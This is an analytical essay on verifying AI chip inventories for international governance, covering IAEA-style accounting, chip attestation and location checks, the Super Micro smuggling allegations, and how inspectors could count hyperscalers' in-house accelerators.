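In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear program. For each one, she looks for an equivalent for AI models or hardware and judges whether it is technically, institutionally and politically feasible, and how soon it could be introduced. She discusses three in detail.

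| IAEA tool | Possible AI equivalent | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of open-source information | Public database of news, company announcements, research and hardware shipments | High |
| Voluntary reports by states | Extra disclosures by AI developers, such as their computing use and outside audits | Medium |
| Itemized list of nuclear material at a facility | Confidential list of the hardware in each data center | Low |

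The database scores well because nobody needs the consent of a government or company to build it. The IAEA's version collects new material twice a day, and analysts check and correct the automatic labels. Epoch AI already does part of this work for AI hardware. It finds data centers through news reports, company announcements and social media, then estimates their capacity from satellite images and building permits.

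Krawec gives her lowest rating to the hardware list, the closest equivalent of a facility account, because no international body has the power to demand it. She does not find the list hard to compile. The Validated End User program supports this view, since a national government has required inventory logs as a condition for receiving chips. An international body would need similar leverage, or a treaty.

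Krawec also recommends comparing information from several sources, as the IAEA does. For accelerators, inspectors could compare the owner's list with factory records, their own counts and public evidence such as satellite images. If the owner lists 20,000 chips but the supplier shipped 30,000 to the facility, inspectors can spot the discrepancy before they inspect any racks.

### Counting chips and counting computation

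Even a perfect chip ledger shows only where the hardware is. An owner can break a rule on training without moving any chips, just as a reactor operator might secretly make plutonium at a declared site. Baker and colleagues therefore describe a separate task, "compute accounting", which checks that a known data center has no large undeclared uses. They treat the search for hidden data centers separately.

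A compute account is measured in chip-hours. A campus with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours available in 30 days. Its operator declares what the chips did, and inspectors try to verify the declaration. They then ask whether the unverified hours would be enough for a forbidden run.

Suppose inspectors can verify 95% of the hours. The remaining 3.6 million hours equal 5,000 chips running all month, which could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. This is 13 times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. To rule out a run of 10²⁴ operations, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.6% of the hours, including those when the operator says the chips were idle. If the limit were 10²⁷, the whole campus would need about four months to break it.

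Several methods could reduce the unverified share. Inspectors could rerun parts of a declared job on computers that both sides trust and check that the results match. Power meters are more useful for this than for the chip ledger, since the load shows roughly how hard the machines worked. Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips with fast links to each other and a slow link to the outside could be used to answer users' questions, but not to contribute efficiently to a larger training run.

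These methods are less mature than counting. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone can identify what chips are doing if a government is trying to disguise it. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify computing use with confidence, but they expect a violator could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. They consider whistleblower programs and staff interviews closer to ready, but are unsure how well these would work.

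The two accounts would also list different companies. Epoch AI counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, while developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do much of their training on rented chips. The owner can report how many accelerators it has, but perhaps only the customer knows what a job was for.

A compute account still depends on the chip ledger, because the available chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the time. If the operator left 1,000 H100s off the ledger, 720,000 chip-hours a month would go unchecked, more than twice as many as a run of 10²⁴ operations needs.

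## What do the identifiers on AI accelerators prove?

An inspector who opens a server needs to match each accelerator inside with an entry in the ledger. Accelerators already carry several kinds of identifier, from printed serial numbers to secret keys stored in the chip. Manufacturers and cloud companies introduced these identifiers to handle warranty claims, manage machines and protect customers' data, not to stop an owner from deceiving an inspector.

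### From printed numbers to secret keys

The simplest identifier is a serial number printed on a board, a server or its box. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using it to trace a random sample of chips through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse records. They rate this check as only slightly effective, since smugglers can forge documents and hide behind shell companies.

Software can also read identifiers. Nvidia's management tool displays a serial number that matches the one printed on the board, and a separate GPU number that isn't printed on any label. Staff can collect thousands of these numbers without opening a server. But the owner controls the computer that reports them and could program it to display any number.

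A secret key is harder to imitate. Each Nvidia data-center GPU since the H100 contains a private key, installed at the factory, that it can use to sign messages. These signatures allow attestation, which is cryptographic proof of a chip's identity or state. Customers who rent a GPU can use attestation to check that the chip is genuine before they send it confidential data.

In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra, an open design for a small security block that a company can build into its own processors, including accelerators. The block derives the chip's identity from a secret set during manufacture. Outsiders can examine the design, but an inspector would still have to find out which accelerator models contain the block.

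Google and Amazon also use separate security chips. Google's Titan sits on a server's main board, checks the software that starts the machine, and gives the machine a cryptographic identity. Amazon's Nitro system consists of several cards and a security chip in each server. Amazon's customers can request a signed statement about the software in their part of a server, but the statement does not list the accelerators installed there.

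Fetter and Garwin's first three requirements for a weapons tag were that nobody could copy it, fool its reader or move it to another item. The table applies these requirements to accelerators.

| Identifier | What it identifies | Hard to copy? | Hard to move to another item? | Hard to fake a reading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | Board, server or box | No | No | No |
| Number read by software | Board or chip | No | Partly; a number stored on the board stays with the board | No, if the owner's computer reports it |
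| Key in an Nvidia GPU | Chip | Yes, unless someone extracts the key | Yes | Only if inspectors rule out a relay |
| Caliptra | The chip it is built into | Yes, unless someone extracts the secret | Yes | Only if inspectors rule out a relay |
| Google's Titan | Server board | Yes, unless someone extracts the key | Partly; accelerators can change while the board stays | Only if inspectors rule out a relay |
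| Amazon's Nitro | Server, or a customer's part of it | Yes, unless someone extracts the key | Partly, for the same reason | Only if inspectors rule out a relay |

A relay is a hidden connection that passes the inspector's question to a genuine chip somewhere else and returns its answer.

Titan and Nitro have the same weakness as a tag on a tank's fender. An owner could remove the accelerators from a server, and the server would still prove its identity correctly. A key inside the accelerator is more like a tag on the turret, because anyone who takes the valuable part also takes the identifier. To combine the two kinds of key, the server's security chip could collect a signature from each accelerator and then sign the resulting list, which would tie the accelerators to the server.

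### Replicas with serial numbers

The Super Micro case shows what can go wrong when inspectors rely on labels. In March 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice charged Wally Liaw, Steven Chang of Super Micro's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. Prosecutors allege that the Southeast Asian company that bought the servers only pretended to be their final user.

The $2.5 billion in the charges is the value of the servers that the Southeast Asian company bought in 2024 and 2025. The prosecutors give a figure for the servers that went on to China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when the defendants allegedly diverted at least $510 million worth.

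According to the Justice Department, the defendants first used their thousands of non-working replicas to deceive Super Micro's compliance staff during an August 2025 audit. They later meant to use some of the same replicas, with serial-number labels, to pass a Commerce Department inspection. AsiaOne dates the preparations for that inspection to December 2025 and reports that, according to the indictment, Sun also made false statements to the department's officer.

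Surveillance cameras at the warehouse recorded people preparing the replicas, and prosecutors published some of the pictures. Inspectors with their own cameras there might have discovered the substitution without testing any servers.

Sun pleaded guilty in October under a deal with prosecutors, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027, according to Constantin. The charges against Liaw and Chang remain allegations. Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw denies the charges, and the court postponed his trial to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that the company had received a grand jury subpoena, as Rubenfeld reported in *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (2026). The lawyer said the company's response could produce documents that matter to the defense.

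Super Micro is not a defendant. Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024* that an internal investigation found no evidence that current senior managers had known of the scheme. The company has received subpoenas and inquiries from the Securities and Exchange Commission and BIS.

A serial number helps inspectors count items but does not prove that the object it is attached to is genuine. If the allegations are true, the warehouse could have held the right number of correctly labeled boxes but almost none of the servers.

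### Asking a chip for a signature

The most direct remedy is to switch on a random sample of accelerators and verify each one's identity. During manufacture, the maker puts a private key in each chip and signs a certificate linking the matching public key to that chip's number. An inspector sends the chip a previously unused random number, which the chip signs with its private key. The inspector checks the signature with the public key, then checks the certificate and looks for the chip's number in the ledger.

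The random number prevents the owner from replaying a recorded answer. Unlike the electronic weapons tag that Fetter and Garwin described, this method does not require inspectors to hold a list of each chip's secrets, so a leak of the inspectors' records would not help a counterfeiter.

A few random tests are enough to detect a large fraud. If half the servers in a warehouse are replicas, five random tests have a 97% chance of finding at least one. If a tenth are replicas, 29 tests have a 95% chance. A simple test of whether a server works would also expose a non-working replica, so the signature is mainly useful for detecting a genuine but undeclared chip.

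A valid signature proves that a device with the right key answered the inspector's question, but not that it was the device in front of the inspector. A replica could contain a small computer that relays the question to the real chip in another country. Inspectors can prevent this by connecting the board to their own test machine in a place without network or radio signals. This is practical for a card they can carry. If the accelerator is in a large liquid-cooled rack, they would probably have to disconnect the rack from outside networks and test the accelerator in place.

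Avellar and Grunewald also consider inspections by live video, which would save travel. An auditor could tell staff to walk to a particular rack, open a server and hold up a code, so that they could not use an old recording. The camera could sign the video with its own key, but this would authenticate the camera and not the servers. They warn that AI can now generate a fake video feed in real time, and they rate video as less effective than a visit. Fake video alone would not deceive an auditor who also required signatures from the chips.

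### Calling chips back

Inspectors can also request that owners send chips to them, as Avellar and Grunewald propose. BIS would pick the chips at random from a central registry, and owners would have to use an established shipping company, which would make it harder to send a chip from the wrong country unnoticed. Staff at the embassy or other receiving office would check the chip and return it.

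This avoids a relay, because the staff have the chip and can test it on their own equipment. They would need secure storage and training to recognize replicas and chips with altered numbers. To limit the cost, BIS could begin in a few places where smuggling risk is high, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption, since data centers replace faulty chips anyway. They cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. That rate is much lower than the 5% assumed for the campus ledger, so it may not apply to every data center. BIS could also lend owners replacement chips from a reserve.

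The burden of return requests depends on whether BIS spreads them across all owners or concentrates them on one. At a replacement rate of 0.45%, owners of 2 million chips would replace about 9,000 a year. BIS would need about 300 requests for a 95% chance of finding a 1% loss across the whole stock, which would add about 3% to the owners' replacement work. But an owner with 2,000 chips would replace about nine a year, and BIS would need about 280 requests for the same chance of finding a 1% loss there. Return requests are therefore better for checking a whole country's imports, or for finding an owner who has sold a large share of its chips, than for detecting a small loss at one company.

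Requests for individual chips also suit some hardware better than others. Nvidia's 72-GPU rack has 18 trays with four GPUs each, and technicians cannot simply unplug one GPU from its board. A request for one chip would therefore take several out of service and might interrupt a job that uses the whole rack.

### Timing the reply

A location check by ping also relies on signed answers. The server at a known place, called a landmark, measures how long the chip takes to answer, and the delay limits the distance:

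greatest possible distance = signal speed × (total delay − processing time) / 2

The division by two accounts for the journey in both directions. In optical fiber, a signal covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore receives an answer after 6 milliseconds, and the chip needs at least 1 millisecond to sign it, the chip can be at most 500 km away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 27 milliseconds to answer through fiber.

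The method can show whether a chip is in Singapore or China, but not which building it is in, because a timing uncertainty of 0.1 milliseconds corresponds to 10 km. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so an extra 2 milliseconds of delay could make it impossible to tell which side of the border a chip is on. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a dense network of landmarks near high-risk countries and a registry of where each chip should be.

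An owner can easily delay a chip's answer by sending it along a longer route. This makes the chip's location less certain, but it can't make a distant chip appear close. A slow answer should prompt further investigation, although network congestion may also delay an honest owner's answer.

A smuggler can make a chip's reply arrive sooner than the regulator expects only if the regulator has assumed a slow connection. Suppose ordinary internet traffic takes 20 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km and back, so the regulator treats a 10-millisecond reply as proof that a chip is within 500 km. A smuggler with a direct fiber line could pass that test from 1,000 km away. The safest calculation uses the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. In the Singapore example, this raises the limit from 500 to 750 km, which still rules out Shenzhen.

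An attacker who controls a landmark can falsify the measurements directly, so the landmarks need protection and the regulator should not rely on just one.

The method also requires the chip to be installed, powered and connected. Avellar and Grunewald note that it reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. In the Super Micro case, the buyer was supposedly storing the servers, so a lack of responses would have proved nothing at first. A regulator would need to limit how long a chip may go without responding before its owner has to produce it. Failure to respond within that limit would then be a reason for a visit or a return request.

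### Stolen keys, costs, privacy and trust

Anyone who extracts a chip's private key can put it in another computer near a landmark and answer from there. Each chip has a different key, so stealing one does not expose the others. Fetter and Garwin preferred unique weapons tags for the same reason. An H100 cost roughly $30,000 in 2025, so an extraction method that cost almost as much per chip would leave smugglers little profit. A cheap method that worked on every chip of one model would be much more serious. Theft of the manufacturer's certificate-signing key would be worse still, since the thief could create valid identities for any number of fake chips.

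Inspectors can sometimes detect a copied key. If responses with the same identity come from two distant places at the same time, at least one of them is false. But smugglers could avoid this detection by keeping the real chip off the network.

Adding keys to chips after sale raises another problem, because the manufacturer must first know which chip is receiving each key. Avellar and Grunewald's plan for location checks includes a software update that would give a secret key to any chip that needs one. If the manufacturer relied on a serial number reported by the owner's computer, it could give the key to the wrong chip, and every later signature made with that key would misidentify the chip.

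Cost is a weaker objection. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million and a network of landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Grunewald estimated that random site visits would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, so for a few million chips the two methods would cost about the same. Pings should become relatively cheaper as the number of chips grows, since one landmark can check many. Either method would cost very little compared with the hardware.

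Owners may also worry about privacy. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that location checks by ping protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. A signed response need not contain anything about the owner's data or models, but frequent responses from every chip could show when a company opens a new site or switches off part of an old one. A regulator could reduce this risk by checking a random sample of chips at random times and keeping the results only as long as necessary.

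Trust in the manufacturer is harder to replace. A dishonest manufacturer could issue a certificate to a replica or give two chips the same identity. When Nvidia sells GPUs to another company, both companies would have to take part in such a fraud. Google and Amazon issue the identities for Titan and Nitro and also own the servers, so neither would need a partner. Russia similarly numbered its own missiles under New START. An outside inspector would need a record that the company could not later change, or evidence from the factories.

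Foreign buyers may worry instead that an American manufacturer's software could do more than report a location. Some industry groups feared that the bill would hurt American sales abroad. Companies that support it disputed this in a letter, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, and its proponents claim it would make sales to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia safer. This commercial argument does not show buyers what the software does. Open designs such as Caliptra would help more because buyers can examine them, but they would still have to trust that the factory followed the design.

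### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act would not necessarily require any of these stronger checks, since on-site inventories would also qualify. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a company headquartered in the United States could instead certify that all its chips are accounted for, if the Commerce Department finds that it keeps continuous and secure control of them.

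The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to American Compass, a think tank that supports it. Rehman, who criticizes the long deadlines, notes that the committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The requirement would apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so it may not cover chips that are already abroad and stay with the same owner.

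Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the defense act that Congress passes every year. In June, Representative Huizenga (2026) proposed an amendment to the House version that would begin with an assessment of possible mechanisms. By July, the Senate's version was also likely to include the bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Banks's office.

According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the last important approval came on 3 December, when Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the measure. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and they expected to release the text within days. As of 5 December the bill was not yet law. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports it, said "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". The department could accept a printed serial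 number, but that would not be a tag in the arms-control sense.

Avellar and Grunewald report that researchers have built a basic location check for the H100, and that Nvidia is developing software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The software will reportedly appear first on Blackwell, the generation after the H100 and H200.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some customers to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Nvidia had earlier presented its fleet-management software as optional. According to Faisal, the requirement applies to neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The requirement should make it easier to notice when an honest customer's chips go missing. But a customer who intends to smuggle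 chips can leave them disconnected, so the requirement's value will depend on whether Nvidia or the government investigates chips that never connect to the software.

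## When is a facility account enough for accelerators a hyperscaler keeps?

Nvidia's software requirement applies to chips the company has sold. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design accelerators for their own data centers, and those chips once seemed simpler to account for because one company held them throughout. In 2026 Google began delivering its chips to other companies' buildings, and Amazon announced that it would sell its chips too. Whether a facility account is enough now depends on the chip and what its owner does with it.

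### Four in-house accelerators

Google's TPU program is the largest. Google designs the chip's architecture, and Broadcom completes the physical design and orders the chips from TSMC. Google does not publish how many TPUs it has. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent $12 billion to $13 billion on them in 2025, up from a little over $7 billion in 2024. One estimate puts shipments in the third quarter of 2026 alone at about 800,000 chips. According to Epoch AI, Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs.

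Amazon announced in February 2026 that more than 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips had "landed", which could mean that they were running or only that Amazon had received them. Epoch AI estimates that about a million Trainium2 chips were at two campuses at the end of 2025, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Madison, Mississippi. TSMC makes the Trainium chips, and Marvell and Alchip help Amazon design them.

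Amazon's stock of AI chips is growing quickly. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that the company was installing one about every 14 seconds, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). That is about 6,200 chips a day, although the figure may include Nvidia GPUs.

Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA are much smaller programs. Epoch AI leaves both out of its ownership totals and notes only that the two companies produce far fewer chips than Google and Amazon. Meta paid Broadcom about $987 million in 2024, roughly a seventh of what Google paid, which suggests the size of MTIA, though some of that may have been for other products.

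### How far "never sold" still holds

Google no longer keeps all of its TPUs. It delivered TPUs to customers' data centers for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026). Google did not name the customers, and it still keeps most TPUs for its own use or rents them out through its cloud. By October, TPUs were running Meta's AI models. *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reports that these TPUs were in Meta's own buildings. Google also sells TPUs through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone, according to *TPU 사업, 경쟁사 2배"⋯구글클라우드, AI 칩 사업 키운다* (정, 2026).

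Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists three larger deals that became public in late October. OpenAI plans to buy TPUs, and Oracle will offer them in its own cloud from 2027. Anthropic's filing to go public includes $161.2 billion of five-year leases for TPU systems, arranged through Broadcom. That is about 13 times what Google spent on TPUs in 2025, although the leases cover whole systems and several years.

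Amazon is about a year behind. In July, Jassy saw a "real chance" of selling Trainium for use outside Amazon's cloud, according to Chen's *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* (2026). Amazon now plans to start these sales in late 2027, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026). EconoTimes' *Amazon Tests Trainium in Third-Party Data Centers Ahead of Systems Rollout* (2026) reports that Amazon is already testing Trainium in data centers it does not operate and intends to offer complete systems instead of separate chips.

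| Accelerator | Number | Makers | Where it runs in 2026 | Does "never sold" still hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | About 800,000 shipped in one quarter of 2026; total undisclosed | Broadcom, TSMC | Google's data centers and some customers' | No |
| Amazon Trainium | Over 1.4 million Trainium2 by February 2026 | TSMC, with Marvell and Alchip | Amazon's data centers, with tests elsewhere | Yes, until late 2027 |
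| Microsoft Maia | Far fewer | TSMC | Microsoft's data centers | Probably, but public evidence is thin |
| Meta MTIA | Far fewer | Broadcom, TSMC | Meta's data centers | Probably, but public evidence is thin |

Renting out a chip, unlike selling it, does not change the ledger of chips. Anthropic probably uses most of the Trainium2 chips, but they stay in Amazon's racks.

### The case for counting by campus

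An in-house fleet is housed at only a few sites. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, inspectors who visited New Carlisle and Madison could have counted nearly three quarters of all Trainium2 chips.

Production is also easier to reconcile with ownership when a company keeps its chips in-house. Every unit the factory ships should end up with that company, whereas thousands of buyers may have received a given model of Nvidia GPU. The chips do pass through other companies first. For example, Amazon (2026) announced that the manufacturer Wiwynn was expanding a Texas plant that makes custom hardware for Amazon's data centers. Inspectors could match what each supplier ships with what the next one receives.

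If a company never sells a chip, there is no lawful resale, so the rule for everyone else is already a ban, which is easier to check than a limit. Anyone who found a TPU in a stranger's warehouse in 2024 would have had evidence from the chip's model alone that something was wrong, without reading its serial number.

A hyperscaler presumably also records where each device is, since it repairs thousands of them and has to know which ones are available. Companies do not publish how accurate these records are, so inspectors would still have to check them against the devices in the racks.

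Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took Nvidia chips equivalent to 300,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China in 2024 and 2025, mostly through server assemblers and smaller cloud companies in Asia. The estimate assumes that none came from hyperscalers, so it isn't evidence that hyperscalers never lose chips. A better reason to expect less diversion from hyperscalers is that an in-house chip is hard to use without its owner's software and networking, though this matters less now that Google supplies both to outside customers.

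### The case for following chips

Scher and Thiergart argue for item-level tracking in *Track AI Chips, Not Data Centers*. A developer can spread a training run over many small sites, which are easy to hide. But the chips come from very few suppliers, so an authority can follow each one from the factory.

Koopmanschap and Barten reached a compatible result in 2026 by dividing enforcement into three tasks. An authority has to stop monitored chips from being used to break the rules, bring newly made chips under monitoring, and find unmonitored chips. They concluded that finding unmonitored chips is the first task to become impossible as the computing power needed for a violation falls.

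Part of the problem is how many buildings look alike. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 MW, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW, enough for about 100. Millions of ordinary businesses also use that much electricity. Cooling equipment also stops being a clue at the smaller scale. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers, which look odd on a small building, but 100 H100s need only the kind of packaged air conditioner found on 43% of US commercial buildings.

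Tracking new chips does not become harder in the same way, because an authority can record each one at the factory whatever the limit is. If it records them all, it has to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Koopmanschap and Barten add that secret chip factories could become feasible if much less advanced hardware were enough for a violation, but even then they expect hidden data centers to be the bigger problem.

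The figure of 10,000 H100s rests on a single study of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The analysis also leaves out legal and commercial barriers. Neither limitation affects the main conclusion much, because a smaller site produces less evidence, whoever is looking for it.

### A balance for the whole fleet

These arguments concern chips whose location nobody has recorded. For a fleet that does not change hands, inspectors can calculate how many chips are somewhere else without finding the place:

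chips elsewhere = chips produced − chips destroyed − chips counted on declared campuses

This applies the formula for material unaccounted for to a whole company. If the company secretly trains a model in fifty basements, the chips there are either missing from a campus or were produced but never delivered to one, just as they would be if they were all in one large hall. Spread-out training and small hidden sites are therefore much weaker objections to accounting for a closed fleet. The narrow supply of chips becomes more important, because the formula is useless without a good production figure.

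Outsiders can't provide that figure. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, 1.8 times the number that Amazon gave a month later. Estimates for older chips are even less certain. Analysts' figures for 2024 imply between about 200,000 and a million Trainium1 and Inferentia chips, Amazon's earlier accelerators. Each has about a fifth of the computing power of an H100, so the difference is about 160,000 H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10²⁷ operations in about ten weeks. Amazon presumably knows the true number, and the analysts' disagreement does not mean that any chips are missing. But unless suppliers have kept their records, inspectors would have to rely on Amazon's own count of its oldest chips.

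Lower limits on training also make a count more demanding. Suppose a fleet has one million chips, each equivalent to 2.3 H100s, as Google's seventh-generation TPU is. Inspectors want a 95% chance of noticing if the number of missing chips is enough to reach the limit in 90 days.

| Largest training run allowed (operations) | Missing chips that could reach it in 90 days | Chips to check at random |
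|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 56,500 | 53 |
| 10²⁵ | 565 | 5,300 |
| 10²⁴ | 57 | 51,000 |

At the lowest limit, inspectors would have to check one chip in twenty. That is a lot of work but feasible, whereas a search for 57 chips in an unknown building would probably fail no matter how many people took part.

### A closed fleet

Suppose this company keeps its million chips on ten campuses, 100,000 on each, and has secretly removed 1,000 from one of them. Those 1,000 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about five days, but would need about 14 years to perform 10²⁷.

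In a closed fleet, new chips arrive from the factory, failed chips go to a supervised shredder, and no other chips enter or leave a campus. A full count of the campus with the loss comes to 99,000 chips. Inspectors can visit the campuses months apart and still add up the counts, after adjusting for arrivals and scrap, because no chip can be counted at two campuses.

Inspectors also need to open only a sample of the servers. If chips sit in trays of four, a campus has 25,000 trays, and at least 250 of them are missing chips, or more if the thief took only one or two from each. Opening about 300 random trays gives a 95% chance of finding a gap. Inspectors don't know which campus to suspect, so they need to open about 300 trays at each, or 3,000 altogether. If they opened only 300 across the whole fleet, the chance of finding a gap would be 26%.

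A roster would show which chips were missing, which would help an investigation but is not needed to detect the loss. Authenticated identifiers would also add little. If the company had filled the gaps with replicas, inspectors could expose them by running a computation on each sampled tray. The only substitutes that would pass are genuine chips from outside the accounts, and there should be none if the production records are complete.

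Scrap is the most likely source of such chips. At a failure rate of 5%, the company destroys 50,000 chips a year. It could shred 1,000 replicas and keep 1,000 working chips that its records list as destroyed. Inspectors who examined about 150 of the 50,000 before shredding would have a 95% chance of finding at least one replica. A failed chip may be unable to sign a message, so inspectors might have to open the package and look at the silicon.

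### Chips that move between campuses

Most companies will want to move chips between campuses. If each campus sends 2,000 a quarter to the others, as in the example ledger for a single campus, the ten campuses exchange 20,000, or twenty times the loss that inspectors are looking for. Counts at one campus a week will then miss the loss, because the company can borrow 1,000 chips from a campus the inspectors have already counted and send them to the one that is short.

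With only ten campuses, inspectors could visit all of them on the same day. Ten teams could manage to open 300 trays each, which would expose the loss without any identifiers.

The company would have to halt transfers for the day and let inspectors see the chips in trucks and warehouses. At the rate Jassy gave, about 43,000 chips would be outside the racks for each week between delivery and installation.

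With a roster, inspectors don't have to visit the campuses at the same time. If they ask to see about 300 listed chips at each campus, they have a 95% chance of exposing the loss, unless the company gives the borrowed chips the missing chips' serial numbers. The company can do this easily if its own software reports the numbers, in which case inspectors would need an authenticated identifier from each chip.

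### Chips in other companies' buildings

Now suppose the company keeps 800,000 chips on eight campuses, places 100,000 in a partner's data center, and sells 100,000 to fifty customers, who get 2,000 each.

A hyperscaler still owns the chips it keeps at a partner's site and can include them in its account, as long as the partner lets inspectors in. But if the partner has bought chips of the same model, inspectors can't tell from a count of the building whether any of the hyperscaler's are missing. They need a list of who owns which chips. Ownership can be unclear even at a company's own campus. For example, Epoch AI expects outside investors to own part of Meta's Hyperion data center. An agreement would do better to make whoever controls the site responsible for its account.

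The sold chips leave the company's account, so a count of its eight campuses will be correct whatever the customers do. Each customer therefore needs its own account, which can be useful even without serial numbers. Epoch AI reports an allegation that Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had ordered from Nvidia. Comparing its orders with a count of its racks could have confirmed or refuted the allegation.

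But customers could lend each other chips before a visit, and inspectors can't easily be at fifty sites on one day. Inspectors would therefore need authenticated identifiers and a roster of owners. Checking six randomly chosen chips at each customer would then be enough. If one customer had resold half of its 2,000 chips, six checks would have a 98% chance of exposing it. If all fifty had each resold 20, the 300 checks together would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one. One campus of 100,000 chips would need the same number of checks, but inspectors would make one visit instead of fifty.

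Selling some of the chips also makes the count of the chips the company keeps less reliable. A company that is missing chips could borrow some from a friendly customer to make up the count, and the borrowed chips would be real, working and of the right model. Once other people lawfully own TPUs, a TPU in an unfamiliar warehouse is no longer suspicious in itself. An inspector has to read its identifying number, look up the owner and check that the number is genuine.

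### Chips that never entered the accounts

In the last case, the factory makes 1,020,000 chips, and the company declares a million. It puts the other 20,000 in an undeclared building. At the ten declared campuses, the count is correct, and every chip on the roster is present and passes an identity check. Inspectors might still encounter one of the 20,000 if the company sent it to a declared site for repair, but they would recognize it only by checking its identifier.

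Financial reports are too imprecise to reveal the surplus. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays between $9,800 and $14,700 for a seventh-generation TPU. At those prices, a company that spent $12 billion could have bought between about 820,000 and 1.2 million TPUs. Inspectors would need unit counts from Broadcom, TSMC and the memory makers.

Identifiers are most useful here if the factory issues them and sends the list directly to the inspectors. Every number then has to correspond to a chip that is on a campus, in transit or destroyed, whether or not the owner declared it. Scher and Thiergart are therefore right about new in-house chips, each of which has to be tracked from the factory to its first campus. After that, the campus account can replace this tracking if the fleet is closed.

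If nobody monitored the factory, inspectors would have to look for the eleventh building. They might find it in satellite images if it held all 20,000 chips, but they probably would not find 200 buildings that held 100 chips each.

### Secrecy, cost and the owner's own records

Companies will object that the size of a fleet is a trade secret. Epoch AI's large error over Trainium2 suggests that outsiders do not know it, and a list of campuses could also help an enemy choose targets. Inspectors need accurate numbers, but nobody has to publish them. A count gives inspectors ten totals, while a roster can reveal how often chips fail and where the company is expanding, so a company that values secrecy has reason to keep its fleet closed and accept counts. A company that needs a roster can submit it encrypted and open only the entries that inspectors choose. It can't hide the total from inspectors,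 because the balance for the whole fleet depends on it. Amazon chose to announce its 1.4 million chips, so at least one company considers a total safe to share.

The cost of inspectors' salaries and travel is a minor objection. Grunewald's estimate of $2.5 million a year for a million chips is about 0.02% of what a million seventh-generation TPUs cost. Interrupting jobs could cost more. If opening each of 3,000 trays stopped a job on 9,000 chips for an hour, the company would lose 27 million chip-hours, or $54 million at the $2 per chip-hour that Epoch AI assumes for renting an H100. The company could avoid most of this loss if inspectors sealed each tray they had chosen and opened it when the current job ended. Inspecting only trays that technicians had already removed for repair would be cheaper still, but the company would then be choosing the sample.

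The owner's control of its own records is a more serious problem, as it was with Russia's missile numbers under New START. But Russia's missile factories answered to the government that supplied the numbers, while a hyperscaler buys from separate companies that keep their own accounts. A secret order of 20,000 TPUs at $12,000 each would add $240 million to Broadcom's sales, or about 1% of its $20 billion in AI chip sales in 2025. Investors would not notice that, but an auditor who could see the orders would. The owner would need Broadcom's help to hide the chips, and probably TSMC's.

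This protection is weaker where a company designs more of the chip itself, as Amazon does, because fewer outsiders see the orders. It would also fail if a government ordered all the companies involved to cheat together. Inspectors can make the ledger harder to falsify by requiring it before they announce which campuses and trays they will check. They would have to attach tags to chips that are already in racks and have no key from the factory, or else rely on counts and seals.

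The following table gives the least demanding check that would work in each situation. Every row except the last assumes that inspectors have reliable production records.

| Condition | Check needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only supervised scrap leaves the campuses | Count, with working tests on a random sample | Trainium, if Amazon stopped moving it between campuses |
| Chips move, but inspectors visit every site on one day or monitor every exit | Count, with the same tests | A fleet on ten campuses |
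| Chips move, visits are on different days, and the owner can't change the numbers | Roster | Chips with numbers that the factory engraved and inspectors read directly |
| Chips move, visits are on different days, and the owner's software reports the numbers | Authentication | A fleet that inspectors check remotely |
| A host's building also holds other owners' chips of the same model | Roster, or authentication if the host might swap labels | TPUs in a smaller cloud company's data center |
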